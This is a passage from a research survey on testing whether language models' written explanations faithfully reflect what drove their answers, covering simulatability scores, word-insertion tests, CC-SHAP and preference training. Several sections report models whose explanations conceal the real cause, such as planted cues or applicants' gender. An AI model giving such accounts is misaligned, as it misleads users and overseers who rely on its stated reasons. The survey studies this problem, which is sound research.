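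None of the existing measures met all three requirements on CoS-E and e-SNLI, mainly because the simulators had already learned a lot in earlier training. On version 1.11 of CoS-E, the gain from giving the simulator the bare answer differed by about 25 points between questions the model answered correctly and those it got wrong. This is probably because the simulator could often predict the model's correct answers without help, but needed the bare answer to predict its wrong ones.

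Chan and colleagues reduced this difference to about 6 points by using a simulator with no earlier training. They also tried to imitate this with five people by shifting every letter in the text to the next one in the alphabet, so that "hello" became "ifmmp". The participants could then match strings but couldn't easily use what they already knew. Seeing the model's answer improved their predictions by 72 points, compared with 52 points for ordinary text.

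But an observer who knows nothing about the world can't judge whether a reason is any good. Such a simulator may detect consistency more cleanly, but it is poorly suited to testing whether an explanation adds knowledge. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the bare answer reveals very little about anyone's reasoning, and they conclude that research should move beyond measures of consistency. Their first requirement is also incompatible with the aim of REV and RORA, which is to give the bare answer almost no credit. Users therefore have to decide whether to test for consistency or for new information.

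### Later measures

Newer measures may still reward explanations that give away the answer. *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* (2025) scores a chain of thought by how much it reduces a model's uncertainty about the correct answer, compared with the question alone. This resembles REV without the vacuous baseline, so a chain that merely states the correct answer should score very well. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) uses several separate scores, including one for new information and one, called "sufficiency", for whether the answer can be predicted from the explanation without seeing the question. Sufficiency counts in an explanation's favor here, but Hase and colleagues use the same property as their sign of leakage.

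Another approach is to not show the simulator the explanation of the answer it has to predict. In *ConSim* (2025), the simulator sees explanations only for earlier examples, then predicts the model's answers to new ones. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) instead has the simulator predict the answer to an altered question. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses only explanations that point to parts of the input, because free text could reveal the answer.

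Withholding the explanation doesn't fully solve the problem either. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) repeated and extended the ConSim experiments on text classification tasks, such as identifying a person's profession from a biography. The simulators often predicted the model's output well with no examples or explanations, and adding explanations changed little. They seemed to be doing the task themselves instead of learning how the model behaved.

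One remedy is to replace the class names with neutral labels such as "Class_0", so that the simulator has to learn from the examples what each label means. But explanations can then reveal these meanings. Poché and colleagues added a control whose explanations only named the predicted class, and it beat every real method they compared it with. They recommend including such a control in every test with neutral labels. The methods they compared described features inside the model instead of giving reasons in free text. Jiang and colleagues' "answer only" explanations serve the same purpose as this control for commonsense questions.

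The older measures are also difficult to use in practice. *Free-text Rationale Generation under Readability Level Control* (2024) reports that the LAS software relies on library versions that are no longer available and that the REV software was hard to apply to new datasets.

### False explanations and unused reasons

None of these measures tests whether an explanation is true. One CommonsenseQA question asks where John found his old water hose, given that it was near his car. A model in Hase and colleagues' study explained that "garage is the only place where you can find old water hoses". The explanation is false but got the highest possible score for a single item because it led the simulator to the model's answer.

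REV can also give false explanations high scores. "Driveways are located in cars" scored 0.43 as an explanation of where to put a car near your house, almost as much as the sensible human explanation (0.48). In a test that deliberately disrupted a model's input, the model answered the housework question with "backache" and defined it as an inability to move in a straight line, an explanation that scored 1.33. False statements don't always score this well, and sentences that merely contained the answer averaged 0.26, compared with 1.14 for human explanations of the same questions. But the scores depend on whether a statement points to the answer, which a false statement can do as well as a true one.

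Agreement with human ratings doesn't remove this concern. Hase and colleagues told raters to consider how well an explanation supported the answer rather than whether it was literally true. Jiang and colleagues told raters not to use their own knowledge to judge whether an explanation was true.

The measures also can't detect when a true explanation played no part in the model's choice. REV and RORA use only the question, the answer and the explanation. If one model picked "air" for the frisbee because it was the last choice and another relied on how frisbees move, the same explanation from both would get the same score.

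LAS differs slightly because its simulator learns from the model's own answers. If a model always picked the last choice, the simulator could learn this pattern and predict the answers without the explanations, so the explanations would not raise the score. But if the pattern affected only some answers, or was too subtle for the simulator to learn, a good explanation could still raise the score without being the reason for the answer.

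## Do explanations mention what changed the model's answer?

To check whether an explanation reflects what led a model to its answer, researchers need to know at least one thing that influenced the answer. They can seldom learn this by looking inside a language model, but they can learn it by changing the question. If they add a word and the model's answer changes, the word must have contributed to the change, so a faithful explanation of the new answer should presumably mention it.

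### The counterfactual test

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, built a test on this idea. It has four steps:

1. A model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The researchers insert a word, or a few consecutive words, into the question and leave the rest as it was.
3. The model answers and explains the new question.
4. If the answer has changed, the researchers search the new explanation for the inserted words. If none of them appears, they count the explanation as unfaithful.

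The test is inconclusive when the model's answer stays the same. Nobody has to judge whether the explanation sounds right, and it doesn't matter whether either answer is the gold answer, so the test avoids both mistakes Jacovi and Goldberg warned against.

One of the CoS-E questions in the study is "Where can books be read?", with the choices "shelf", "table" and "backpack". The model chose "table" and explained that people usually read books there. When the researchers changed the question to "Where outside can books be read?", it chose "backpack" and wrote, "books are usually stored in backpacks". The word "outside" might favor a backpack over a table, but the explanation doesn't mention being outside and would fit the original question just as well.

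Another question was what happens when someone spends money without paying it back. The model first chose "debt". After "increasingly" was inserted before "spending", it chose "bankruptcy" and wrote that this "is the only option that is a result of spending money". That is false, and it conflicts with the model's first answer. Mentioning that the spending was increasing would have made the explanation more convincing and more faithful.

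Atanasova and colleagues used two methods to find words that change a model's answer when inserted into the question. The simpler one put a random adjective before a noun or a random adverb before a verb. The other used a T5 model trained to fill short gaps in a question with words that fit a given answer. They gave T5 an answer that the tested model had not chosen, and it proposed words that might make the tested model choose that answer. With either method, they tried four candidates at each of four positions in the question.

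### Results on CoS-E

The tested models were also T5 models, in the four set-ups that Hase and colleagues compared. The table combines the results of both search methods on the three-choice version of CoS-E.

| Set-up | Questions where an insertion changed the answer (%) | Of these, explanation omits the inserted words (%) | Unfaithful explanations, as a share of all questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
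| Explains every choice, then picks one | 63.6 | 81.8 | 52.0 |
| Explains, then answers | 67.5 | 87.5 | 59.0 |
| Answers, then explains | 56.8 | 85.6 | 48.6 |
| Answers and explains separately | 59.9 | 85.3 | 51.1 |

The researchers changed the model's answer to roughly six in ten questions, and the new explanation usually didn't mention the words that caused the change. No set-up did clearly better than the others across the three datasets. On CoS-E, the model that explained before answering had the highest failure rate, even though it could use its explanation when choosing an answer.

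These percentages don't show how often an ordinary explanation is unfaithful, because the researchers tried many insertions for each question and counted a failure if even one explanation omitted the inserted words. For the set-up in the first row, the failure rate was about 76% with random insertions, 75% with insertions from the editor, and 82% with both searches combined. The combined rate is higher only because more attempts give more chances to find a failure. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge that a longer search could raise the rates further. They also warn that a model could pass the test perfectly and still write unfaithful explanations.

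The rates were lower on e-SNLI, where between 49% and 58% of explanations omitted the inserted words when an insertion changed the answer. Part of the difference may come from copying. Unlike CoS-E explanations, many e-SNLI explanations follow templates such as "X is the same as Y", which the model fills with pieces of the two sentences, so an inserted word can easily end up in the explanation.

Atanasova and colleagues also tested whether a model's explanation leads it back to the same answer, as it should if the reasons in it are the model's own. They used ComVE, where a model picks which of two sentences defies common sense. They replaced the sensible sentence with the model's explanation and expected the model to reject the same sentence as before. It failed to do so in 23% to 40% of cases, depending on the set-up. One model rejected "Monkeys have long necks" in favor of a sentence about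 giraffes, explaining that monkeys have short necks. Given a choice between that explanation and "Monkeys have long necks", it rejected the explanation. The researchers couldn't run this test on CoS-E because they found no rule for turning its explanations into new questions.

### Why copying the question passes

Siegel and colleagues (2024) pointed out that a model could get a perfect score on the counterfactual test by copying the whole question as its explanation. The copy would always include the inserted word, but a reader would learn nothing about which words mattered. An informative explanation has to mention the words that influenced the answer and leave out those that didn't.

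They also objected to counting only changes of answer. Inserting a word that raises a choice's probability from 49% to 51% may change the model's answer, in which case the original test counts the word as important. A word that raises the probability from 1% to 49% has a much larger effect, but the test doesn't count it if the answer stays the same.

Siegel and colleagues therefore measure the effect of an insertion by the total variation distance (TVD) between the model's probabilities before and after it:

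TVD = ½ × the sum, over all choices, of |probability before − probability after|

The result is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if all the probability moves to choices that had none. Halving the sum avoids counting each shift twice, since any probability that leaves one choice arrives at another.

*Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the calculation with a question about what hitting the side of a horse causes. Inserting "frequently" before "hitting" changed a Mistral model's probabilities as follows, while the other two choices stayed at zero.

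| Choice | Before (%) | After (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| movement | 90.7 | 24.5 | 66.2 |
| fear | 0.0 | 39.2 | 39.2 |
| running | 9.3 | 36.2 | 26.9 |

The changes add up to 132.3 points, and half of that gives a TVD of about 0.66. The model changed its answer from "movement" to "fear" and explained that frequently hitting a horse can frighten it, because the horse may take this as a threat or punishment. The explanation mentions the inserted word and gives it a sensible role in the reasoning.

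The correlational counterfactual test uses many such insertions. For each one, the researchers record the TVD and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word, then calculate the Pearson correlation between the two. Pearson's correlation is the covariance of two quantities divided by the product of their standard deviations. Here, one quantity is simply 1 for a mention and 0 for no mention. If p is the share of explanations that mention the word, the covariance is p(1 − p) times the difference in average TVD between insertions with and without a mention. The standard deviation of the mentions is √(p(1 − p)). Dividing gives:

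correlation = (average TVD with a mention − average TVD without) / (standard deviation of TVD) × √(p(1 − p))

The correlation is positive if the words that explanations mention tend to have larger effects than the words they leave out. If a model mentions words regardless of their effect, the expected correlation is zero, however many it mentions. If a model always copies the question into its explanation, p is 1 and the correlation is undefined, because there are no left-out words to compare.

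### Llama 2 on three datasets

Siegel and colleagues applied both tests to Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Each prompt contained 20 solved examples with human-written explanations for the models to imitate. They used ECQA instead of CoS-E because its explanations are more detailed. The inserted words were random adjectives and adverbs, and another Llama 2 model filtered out those that made the least sense.

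The table shows the results for the largest model when it answered first.

| Dataset | Accuracy before insertions (%) | Explanations that omit a word that changed the answer (%) | Correlation between effect and mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 85.5 | 29.3 | 0.411 |
| ECQA | 79.7 | 24.1 | 0.083 |
| ComVE | 97.7 | 70.0 | 0.172 |

The model's ECQA explanations were the most faithful of the three sets by the original test but the least faithful by the correlational test. They mentioned most of the inserted words, whether or not the words changed the answer. On ECQA, whether an explanation mentions a word accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the word's effect (the squared correlation), compared with about 17% on e-SNLI.

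The correlation must be low mainly because the inserted words that explanations mentioned had hardly more effect than those they left out. Frequent mentions explain little of the low correlation. If the proportion p of explanations that mention the inserted word is three-quarters, the factor √(p(1 − p)) is 0.43, not far below its maximum of 0.5.

Siegel and colleagues suggest that ECQA explanations score this way because they are wordy and repeat much of the question. The score would then be a side effect of ECQA's format, because a model that discusses all five choices has many chances to repeat the question's wording. The researchers caution that the example explanations in a prompt can affect faithfulness as much as the choice of model does. The score of 0.083 therefore applies to Llama 2 when it imitates ECQA, and Llama 2 might explain the same answers more faithfully in another style.

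The largest model had the highest correlations on e-SNLI and ComVE, but model size made little difference on ECQA, where the correlations for all three models ranged from 0.036 to 0.083. When the models explained before answering, the smallest scored higher (0.065) than the largest (0.038), although both figures are close to zero.

### A simpler correlation

The correlational test needs the probability of every choice, which companies often don't reveal for their models. Even with open models, the probabilities can be hard to extract when the answer comes after an explanation. In the 2025 study, Siegel and colleagues therefore replaced the TVD with a plain yes or no for whether the answer changed. The correlation between two yes-or-no quantities is called the phi coefficient. It can be calculated from four counts:

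- a: the answer changed, and the explanation mentions the word
- b: the answer stayed the same, and the explanation mentions the word
- c: the answer changed, and the explanation omits the word
- d: the answer stayed the same, and the explanation omits the word

phi = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

Suppose researchers insert 100 words and 10 of them change the answer. Explainer A writes long explanations that mention 8 of these 10 words, but also 72 of the other 90. Explainer B mentions 5 of the 10 and 9 of the 90. For A, ad and bc are both 144, so phi is zero. For B, phi is (405 − 45) / √(14 × 86 × 10 × 90), or about 0.35.

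| | Explainer A | Explainer B |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions among the 10 words that changed the answer | 8 | 5 |
| Mentions among the other 90 words | 72 | 9 |
| Score on the original test | 80% | 50% |
| Phi | 0 | 0.35 |
| Area under the curve (explained below) | 0.5 | 0.7 |

A does better on the original test, but B's mentions are more informative. Of the 80 words that A mentions, 8 (10%) changed the answer. That is the same rate as among all the inserted words, so A's mentions don't help a reader tell which words changed the answer. Of the 14 words that B mentions, 5 (36%) changed the answer.

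Using yes or no again reintroduces the problem of small shifts around 50%, but Siegel and colleagues found that such cases are rare. Across all the models and prompts in their study, phi accounted for 92% of the variation in the full correlational score. The original test accounted for only 6%, so it measures something largely different from the full score.

Phi also has a weakness, because it depends on how often insertions change the answer. If 50 of the 100 words had changed the answer, and B had mentioned the same proportion of each group as before (25 of the 50 that changed it and 5 of the 50 that didn't), phi would have been 0.44 instead of 0.35. Differences in phi between datasets or models can therefore partly reflect how often insertions change the answer.

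### Allowing for length

A and B might even be the same model with different instructions. Asking for a comprehensive explanation will probably produce one that mentions more of the words that mattered and more of those that didn't. To separate this effect from faithfulness, Siegel and colleagues treat explanations as a detector of important words. The hit rate is the share of answer-changing words that the explanations mention, and the false alarm rate is the share of other inserted words that they mention. A's hit rate and false alarm rate are both 0.8, while B's are 0.5 and 0.1.

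On a graph with false alarm rate on the horizontal axis and hit rate on the vertical axis, an explainer that never mentions an inserted word is at (0, 0), and one that copies every question is at (1, 1). Explainers on the straight line between these points do no better than chance. A is on this line, which has an area of 0.5 beneath it. B is above the line, at (0.1, 0.5), and the area under the lines joining (0, 0) to B and B to (1, 1) is 0.7. For any single point, the area is (1 + hit rate − false alarm rate) / 2.

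The researchers' measure, F-AUROC, uses five prompts for each model. Four ask for explanations that are "very concise", "concise", "comprehensive" or "very comprehensive", and the fifth doesn't mention length. The researchers plot a point for each prompt, draw the outer boundary around these points and the corners of the graph, and measure the area beneath it. A model scores well if it mentions many important words when asked for detail and still picks out the important ones when asked to be brief. If its explanations don't change with the instructions, the extra prompts don't raise its score.

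The area can't fall below 0.5, because the boundary always includes the straight line, so chance can raise a model's score above 0.5 when data is limited. This matters most when few insertions change the answer, because the hit rate is then calculated from few cases.

### Results for 75 models

The extended version of the study covers 75 models with up to 110 billion parameters. Of these, 34 were only pretrained to continue text, and 41 were also trained to follow instructions. Most came from open families such as Qwen, Gemma and Mistral, but the study also includes GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and five Gemini models. All of these models are now old. The datasets were again ECQA, e-SNLI and ComVE, with 20,000 altered questions for each.

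Each prompt had ten solved examples, and the researchers tested every model with the explanation before and after the answer. The pretrained models needed human-written explanations to imitate. The instruction-tuned models could explain without them, so the researchers ran these models both with and without them, at each of the five length settings. This made 2,664 combinations of model, dataset and prompt.

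Faithfulness rose with model size. Within each family, larger models answered more questions correctly and had larger areas under the curve. In the Qwen 2.5 family (0.5 to 72 billion parameters), the larger models had more hits and fewer false alarms, so they weren't just writing longer explanations. This is more encouraging than the flat scores of the three Llama 2 models on ECQA.

Some of the trend probably comes from very small models that could hardly explain anything. One question asks what was near some moss that was slippery from constant moisture. When the researchers described the moss as "variegated", a Qwen model with half a billion parameters changed its answer from "forest" to "bridge". Its entire explanation was that the correct option was "bridge". The smallest models often failed to produce usable output, so there is little data on them. But the improvement continued among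 models well above this size.

Instruction tuning made no clear difference. Instruction-tuned models had higher phi scores than pretrained models on ECQA, but lower scores on e-SNLI. The length of the human explanations probably accounts for much of this. ECQA's explanations are longer than those instruction-tuned models write by default, and pretrained models that imitated them had more hits and more false alarms. The human explanations in e-SNLI and ComVE are shorter, and imitating them reduced both. After allowing for length, pretrained and instruction-tuned models of the same size were often about equally faithful.

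An example from a pretrained Mistral model shows how imitation leads to false alarms. The word "crushingly" was inserted into a question about what emotional state people are likely to experience when they compete for resources. The word had no measurable effect on the model's answer, "aggression", but the explanation repeated the question's wording, including "crushingly". It then dismissed the other choices as unrelated to the question, a phrase common in ECQA.

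Instruction-tuned models also produce false alarms, especially when asked for detail. One question describes some black and white keys and asks what they were attached to. When the researchers added "shoddily" before "attached", a large Qwen model remained completely certain that the answer was a piano, but its explanation discussed what "shoddily" might mean for the piano. A reader could reasonably find this thorough, but the test counts it as a false alarm because the added word didn't affect the answer.

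Explaining before answering typically improved neither accuracy nor faithfulness. The researchers suggest that these tasks may not require models to reason before answering. Sprague and colleagues likewise found that chain of thought helps little on commonsense questions.

### What inserted words can miss

Inserting random adjectives and adverbs often makes a question strange. Siegel and colleagues found that many of the best 20% were still unnatural, so in the later study they kept only the best 5%. Even then, one question asked what you should "outlandishly" do if your pens don't work. When a model changes its answer to a question like this, it may be reacting to the odd wording, and it is unclear what a good explanation would be. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) addresses this by instructing GPT to write 20 coherent, meaningful insertions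 for each item.

Even natural adjectives and adverbs are only some of the words that matter. The answers to CommonsenseQA questions depend largely on nouns and verbs, such as the river someone wants to stand on or the food a hiker has to store. A model's explanations might describe the effect of an added adverb accurately but the role of the nouns and verbs inaccurately, or the reverse.

A single insertion can also fail to reveal a reason the model uses. If a question already contains enough evidence for an answer, adding equally good evidence will hardly change the probabilities. An explanation that mentions the new evidence then counts as a false alarm, although the model may be relying on it. Conversely, an inserted word might change the answer only by drawing the model's attention to another part of the question. Atanasova and colleagues assume that this is rare and that the explanation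 should mention the inserted word anyway.

Searching for the inserted word is another weak point, because an explanation can mention the word without correctly explaining its role. When asked what would happen if you are sleeping well, a Qwen 2.5 model chose "dreams" and wrote that relaxation is not the most common outcome. When the researchers inserted "unexpectedly", it chose "relaxation" and wrote that good sleep typically leads to it. The new explanation passes the word search because it includes the phrase "unexpectedly sleeping well". But the reason it gives applies equally to the original question, for which the model had rejected "relaxation".

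An explanation can also pass the test even if it makes a false claim. One question says that humans have a long digestive tract and asks what they do. When the researchers changed "humans" to "anaemic humans", another Qwen model switched its answer from "excrete" to "eat meat". It explained that people with anaemia often have a longer digestive tract to absorb more nutrients, which is untrue. The test can't tell whether this explanation is faithful to an error in the model or whether the model made it up to fit the answer.

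Word matching can also miss real mentions. For a question about where salmon "famously" spawn, the explanation said that salmon are "known for" spawning in rivers, which means much the same thing. Word matching also wrongly counts a mention when an explanation names a word only to call it irrelevant. Siegel and colleagues tried using language models to judge mentions instead, but early results suggested that this would introduce other errors. In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) make the more basic objection that many such tests measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other.

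Siegel and colleagues are also cautious about the trend with size. Pretrained models that imitated human explanations were about as faithful as models explaining in their own words, which suggests that people and models may treat similar things as important in these tasks. If there is one natural way to solve a problem and a model is good enough to use it, a convincing explanation will usually be faithful too. The model could write such an explanation by saying what a person would say, without being able to report on its own workings. High scores on everyday questions therefore don't show that a model would be equally faithful when people would disapprove of its real reason.

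### Reasons that people would not accept

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) tested models in situations where a convincing explanation is likely to differ from a faithful one. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, they took reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard and questions about social stereotypes from BBQ, and added cues that should not affect the answers. In the reasoning tasks, they either arranged the solved examples so that the correct choice was always first or had the user suggest an answer. The models often shifted toward the answer the cue favored, but their chains of thought gave other reasons and hardly ever mentioned the cue.

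An explanation that gave an answer's position in the list as the reason for choosing it could be faithful, but it would convince nobody. The human explanations that models learn from rarely include such reasons. If a model chose "air" for the frisbee only because it was the last option, inserting an adverb wouldn't reveal this, but moving "air" to another position might.

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) changes whole concepts instead of adding single words. In one example, GPT-3.5 compared two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman, each with a short description of their strengths. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped only the applicants' genders, it chose the older applicant, now a woman, in 70% of trials. The explanations cited age, skills and personal traits, but never gender.

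To find such patterns automatically, Matton and colleagues have a second language model list the concepts in a question and rewrite the question with one concept changed or removed. They compare the tested model's answers before and after each change to estimate the concept's effect. The second model also judges how often the explanations imply that the concept mattered. The tested model's faithfulness on a question is the correlation between these two quantities across the question's concepts. Most questions contain only a few concepts, so the researchers combine information from similar questions to make the estimates more reliable.

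They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a social bias task and on medical questions. In the first task, some explanations hid the influence of social bias, and explanations from all three models hid the influence of safety measures. In the second, explanations were misleading about which evidence had affected the answer. Because the method identifies the concepts involved, it is more informative than a single score. For example, someone who knows that a model's explanations hide gender bias can avoid using that model to compare job applicants, even if its explanations are reliable elsewhere.

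The same approach would suit commonsense questions. Researchers could change "a frisbee in play" to "a lost frisbee" and see whether the model's answer and explanation both changed. Unlike most random adverbs, this detail should affect the answer, and the edited question would also read more naturally.

Planted cues are becoming less useful for testing the strongest models. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) note in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that these models are harder to bias, which leaves fewer changed answers to examine. They instead measure simulatability, which is how well an observer can predict a model's answers to related questions. Across 18 leading models, the explanations consistently improved the predictions, though they remained imperfect.

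## Do the answer and its explanation rest on the same parts of the question?

Word-insertion tests check whether an explanation mentions an inserted word that changed the answer. Another approach compares the words in the question that influenced the answer with those that influenced the explanation. Suppose a model answers "air" to the question about the frisbee in play mainly because of the words "in play", but would write much the same explanation without them. The explanation is then unlikely to describe why the model chose "air", even if it sounds sensible.

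An explanation can depend on a word in the question without repeating it. For example, a sentence about a disc skimming through the air may depend on the word "frisbee". Comparing what the answer and the explanation depend on therefore requires an attribution method, which estimates each word's influence, rather than a search for repeated words. The results are only as reliable as those estimates.

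### Two tests on T5

Wiegreffe and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*. They fine-tuned T5-Base, a small model, on both versions of CoS-E and on e-SNLI to write an answer followed by an explanation. They worried that a model trained to answer and explain might learn to do each well separately, so that its explanations had nothing to do with its answers.

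Camburu and colleagues' two-network design would force a connection between the answer and the explanation, but it suits commonsense questions poorly because human explanations often make sense only when read with the question. On the five-choice version of CoS-E, a model given the human explanation and the answer choices reached 68.6% accuracy, compared with 80.8% when it was also given the question. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore used a single model and tested whether its answers and explanations were associated.

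In the first test, the researchers added random noise to the numbers that represent each word inside the model. If the answer and the explanation are associated, both should tolerate weak noise and start to fail at about the same noise level. If one failed at a much lower level than the other, the model would seem to produce them separately. The researchers measured the quality of explanations by how much the explanations helped another model pick the gold answer.

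Answers and explanations deteriorated at similar noise levels. On the three-choice version of CoS-E, accuracy fell most steeply as the variance of the noise rose from 15 to 20, and explanation quality was lowest at 20. For the question about eating a hamburger with friends, the model still answered "have fun" at a variance of 15, and explained that having fun is the only thing people are trying to do. At 20, it gave no valid answer and wrote "a hamburger is a hamburger". The other two datasets led to similar conclusions.

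This is weak evidence of a connection. Strong enough noise stops a model from producing language at all, so it would probably ruin two unrelated outputs at about the same noise level.

In the second test, Wiegreffe and colleagues estimated how important each word was to the answer and, separately, to the explanation. They used the gradient, which measures how much a tiny change in the numbers representing a word would change the model's score for its output. They then hid the 10%, 20% or 30% of words most important to the answer, retrained the model on what was left, and checked whether this harmed its explanations more than hiding random words did. They also hid the words most important to the explanation and measured the accuracy of the answers.

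The model passed in both directions on all three datasets, but a comparison with random words is easy to pass. Random words include "the" and "of", which matter little to any output, whereas "hamburger" and "friends" matter to almost anything a model might write about the question. Parcalabescu and Frank later criticized both tests for loose thresholds and for design choices the researchers had not justified.

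Wiegreffe and colleagues describe association between a model's answer and its explanation as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. If the two were unrelated inside the model, the explanation could describe the answer's causes only by luck. But a model might choose "air" only because the word often appears near "frisbee", then explain that thrown discs glide. Both outputs would depend heavily on "frisbee", yet the explanation would be unfaithful. Comparing the influence of the question's words can't show whether the model used the outside knowledge that its explanation adds.

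### CC-SHAP

In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank turn the comparison into a score called CC-SHAP. It uses Shapley values, which divide a joint result among its contributors. To calculate them, the researchers hide different combinations of words and record how the probability of the model's output changes when they restore each word.

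Suppose a question has only two parts, "frisbee" and "in play". The probability of "air" is 0.2 with both parts hidden, 0.4 with only "frisbee" visible, 0.3 with only "in play" visible, and 0.9 with both visible. Revealing "frisbee" adds 0.2 if "in play" is hidden and 0.6 if it is visible, so the Shapley value of "frisbee" is the average, 0.4. Revealing "in play" adds 0.1 if "frisbee" is hidden and 0.5 if it is visible, so its Shapley value is 0.3. The two values add up to 0.7, the full rise from 0.2 to 0.9.

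The researchers divide each word's value by the sum of all the values, ignoring minus signs, so that they can compare outputs with different probabilities. For an explanation, they do this for every token the model generates and take the average. CC-SHAP is the cosine similarity between the two resulting lists:

CC-SHAP = Σ(aᵢ × eᵢ) / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σeᵢ²)

Here, aᵢ is the contribution of word i to the answer and eᵢ is its contribution to the explanation. The score is 1 if the two lists of contributions are proportional, around 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if the words that favored one output tended to count against the other. The table compares two explanations of the answer "air", using made-up contributions for three words of the question.

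| Word | Contribution to the answer | Contribution to explanation A | Contribution to explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| frisbee | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| play | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| likely | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| **CC-SHAP** | | 0.98 | 0.34 |

"Play" mattered most to the answer and to explanation A, but it counted slightly against explanation B, which depended mainly on "frisbee".

Parcalabescu and Frank tested 11 open models, all now old, on 100 examples from each of five tasks, including e-SNLI and ComVE but not CommonsenseQA. The samples were small because the calculation takes about four minutes per example. For explanations written after the answer, average scores ranged from −0.09 to 0.12 on ComVE and from −0.11 to 0.18 on e-SNLI, so the words that influenced the answers had little relation to the words that influenced the explanations. The chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral tended to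 score higher than the versions without chat training. Larger models did not clearly score higher than smaller ones.

Another example, "Where can books be read?", comes from the word-insertion study. Inserting "outside" hardly changed how much the other words contributed to the answer, but in every model except GPT-2 it did change how much they contributed to the explanation.

A low score isn't always a fault, because an ECQA-style explanation, which has to refute four distractors, may depend on words the model hardly needed to choose its answer. Parcalabescu and Frank consider similar contributions necessary for faithfulness, but acknowledge that nobody knows how much the processes behind an answer and its explanation can differ before the explanation becomes unfaithful.

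### Self-consistency or faithfulness?

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that existing tests, including their own, do not measure faithfulness. Most of these tests change a question and check whether the model's outputs still fit together, which the two researchers call self-consistency. A model could pass and still produce its answers and explanations through separate internal processes, or it could have learned to give consistent but deceptive accounts. An untried edit might also reveal an inconsistency in a model that has passed. They compare such tests to a long police interrogation, and a test of the model's inner workings to a lie detector.

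They also found that the tests give different results. On e-SNLI, the share of one Llama 2 model's explanations that counted as faithful ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. The tests evidently don't all measure the same thing, though some of the gap arises because some explanations were written before the answer and others after it.

Siegel and colleagues reply that tests based on changing the question reveal something about a model's reasoning. If inserting a word shifts the probabilities of the answers, even by too little to change the final answer, the model's output depends on that word in that context. They add that looking inside a model is not automatically more reliable. One method searched a model's internal activations for signs that it was giving an answer it internally represented as false, but later researchers found that the method often picked up unrelated features.

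This answers only part of the objection. A shift in probability shows that a word mattered, but not how the model used it. CC-SHAP has the same limitation because it scores each word's influence without describing the word's role.

### Training for agreement

Researchers have also tried to train models so that their answers and explanations depend on the same words. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) first collected over 85,000 answers and 428,000 explanations from two Llama 3 models on four multiple-choice datasets, including ECQA. Shapley values would have taken too long to compute, so they used two faster attribution methods. LIME hides random sets of words and fits a simple formula to the model's output, in which each word adds or subtracts a fixed amount. Layer integrated gradients (LIG) adds up the output's sensitivity to each word as the input changes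 gradually from a blank to the real question.

For each question, the model gave one answer and wrote five explanations of it. Cosine similarity barely distinguished between the five. With LIME and the larger, eight-billion-parameter model, it averaged 0.077 for the worst explanation of an ECQA answer and 0.087 for the best. Admoni and colleagues therefore preferred Spearman's rank correlation, which only compares the order of the words by importance. It averaged 0.05 for the worst explanation, 0.32 for the best and 0.18 overall. Agreement was practically the same for correct answers (0.186) and wrong ones (0.182), so a model's accuracy does not indicate how well its answers and explanations agree.

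In one example, the smaller model chose "windy" for a question about sails. Its best explanation, that wind fills the sails, had a correlation of 0.25, while its worst, which focused on calm seas, had a correlation of 0.08.

The researchers then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs to make one more likely and the other less likely. Each pair consisted of the explanations with the highest and lowest correlations for a question. For comparison, they trained another model only to imitate the best explanations. The table shows the rank correlations for the larger model on ECQA, using LIME.

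| Training | Worst of five | Average | Best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.050 | 0.182 | 0.313 |
| DPO on best and worst explanations | 0.079 | 0.206 | 0.335 |
| Imitating the best explanations | −0.035 | 0.107 | 0.245 |

DPO increased agreement only slightly. Admoni and colleagues report a 57% improvement for the worst explanations, but agreement for these started close to zero. Accuracy hardly changed, falling from 70.3% to 69.7%. Training the model only to imitate good explanations made agreement considerably worse, so the training needed to include bad explanations as well.

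The gain carried over to other datasets, but not clearly to another family of models. After training on ECQA, the larger model's average rose from 0.195 to 0.216 on CODAH, another commonsense dataset, and from 0.118 to 0.135 on a set of difficult science questions. When the researchers trained a Qwen 2.5 model on ECQA in the same way, the correlation for the worst explanations rose only from 0.1083 to 0.1087, while the median fell from 0.242 to 0.232. This is no real improvement, although the researchers describe it as the same trend.

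Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, trained two Tulu 2 models to give one-word explanations. The tasks were judging the sentiment of social media posts, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and identifying the topic of news headlines. To find the most influential word, the researchers replaced words with a placeholder, one at a time, and saw which replacement most reduced the probability of the model's answer. They then trained the models to name that word. At test time, an explanation counted as faithful if replacing the word it named changed the answer.

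For sentiment, the share of faithful explanations rose from 12.0% to 30.0% for the smaller model and from 14.0% to 25.5% for the larger one. Even among the explanations used for training, only 30% to 34% were faithful, because many answers stay the same whichever single word is removed. Most other results also improved, but the smaller model's share on news topics fell from 24.8% to 19.9%.

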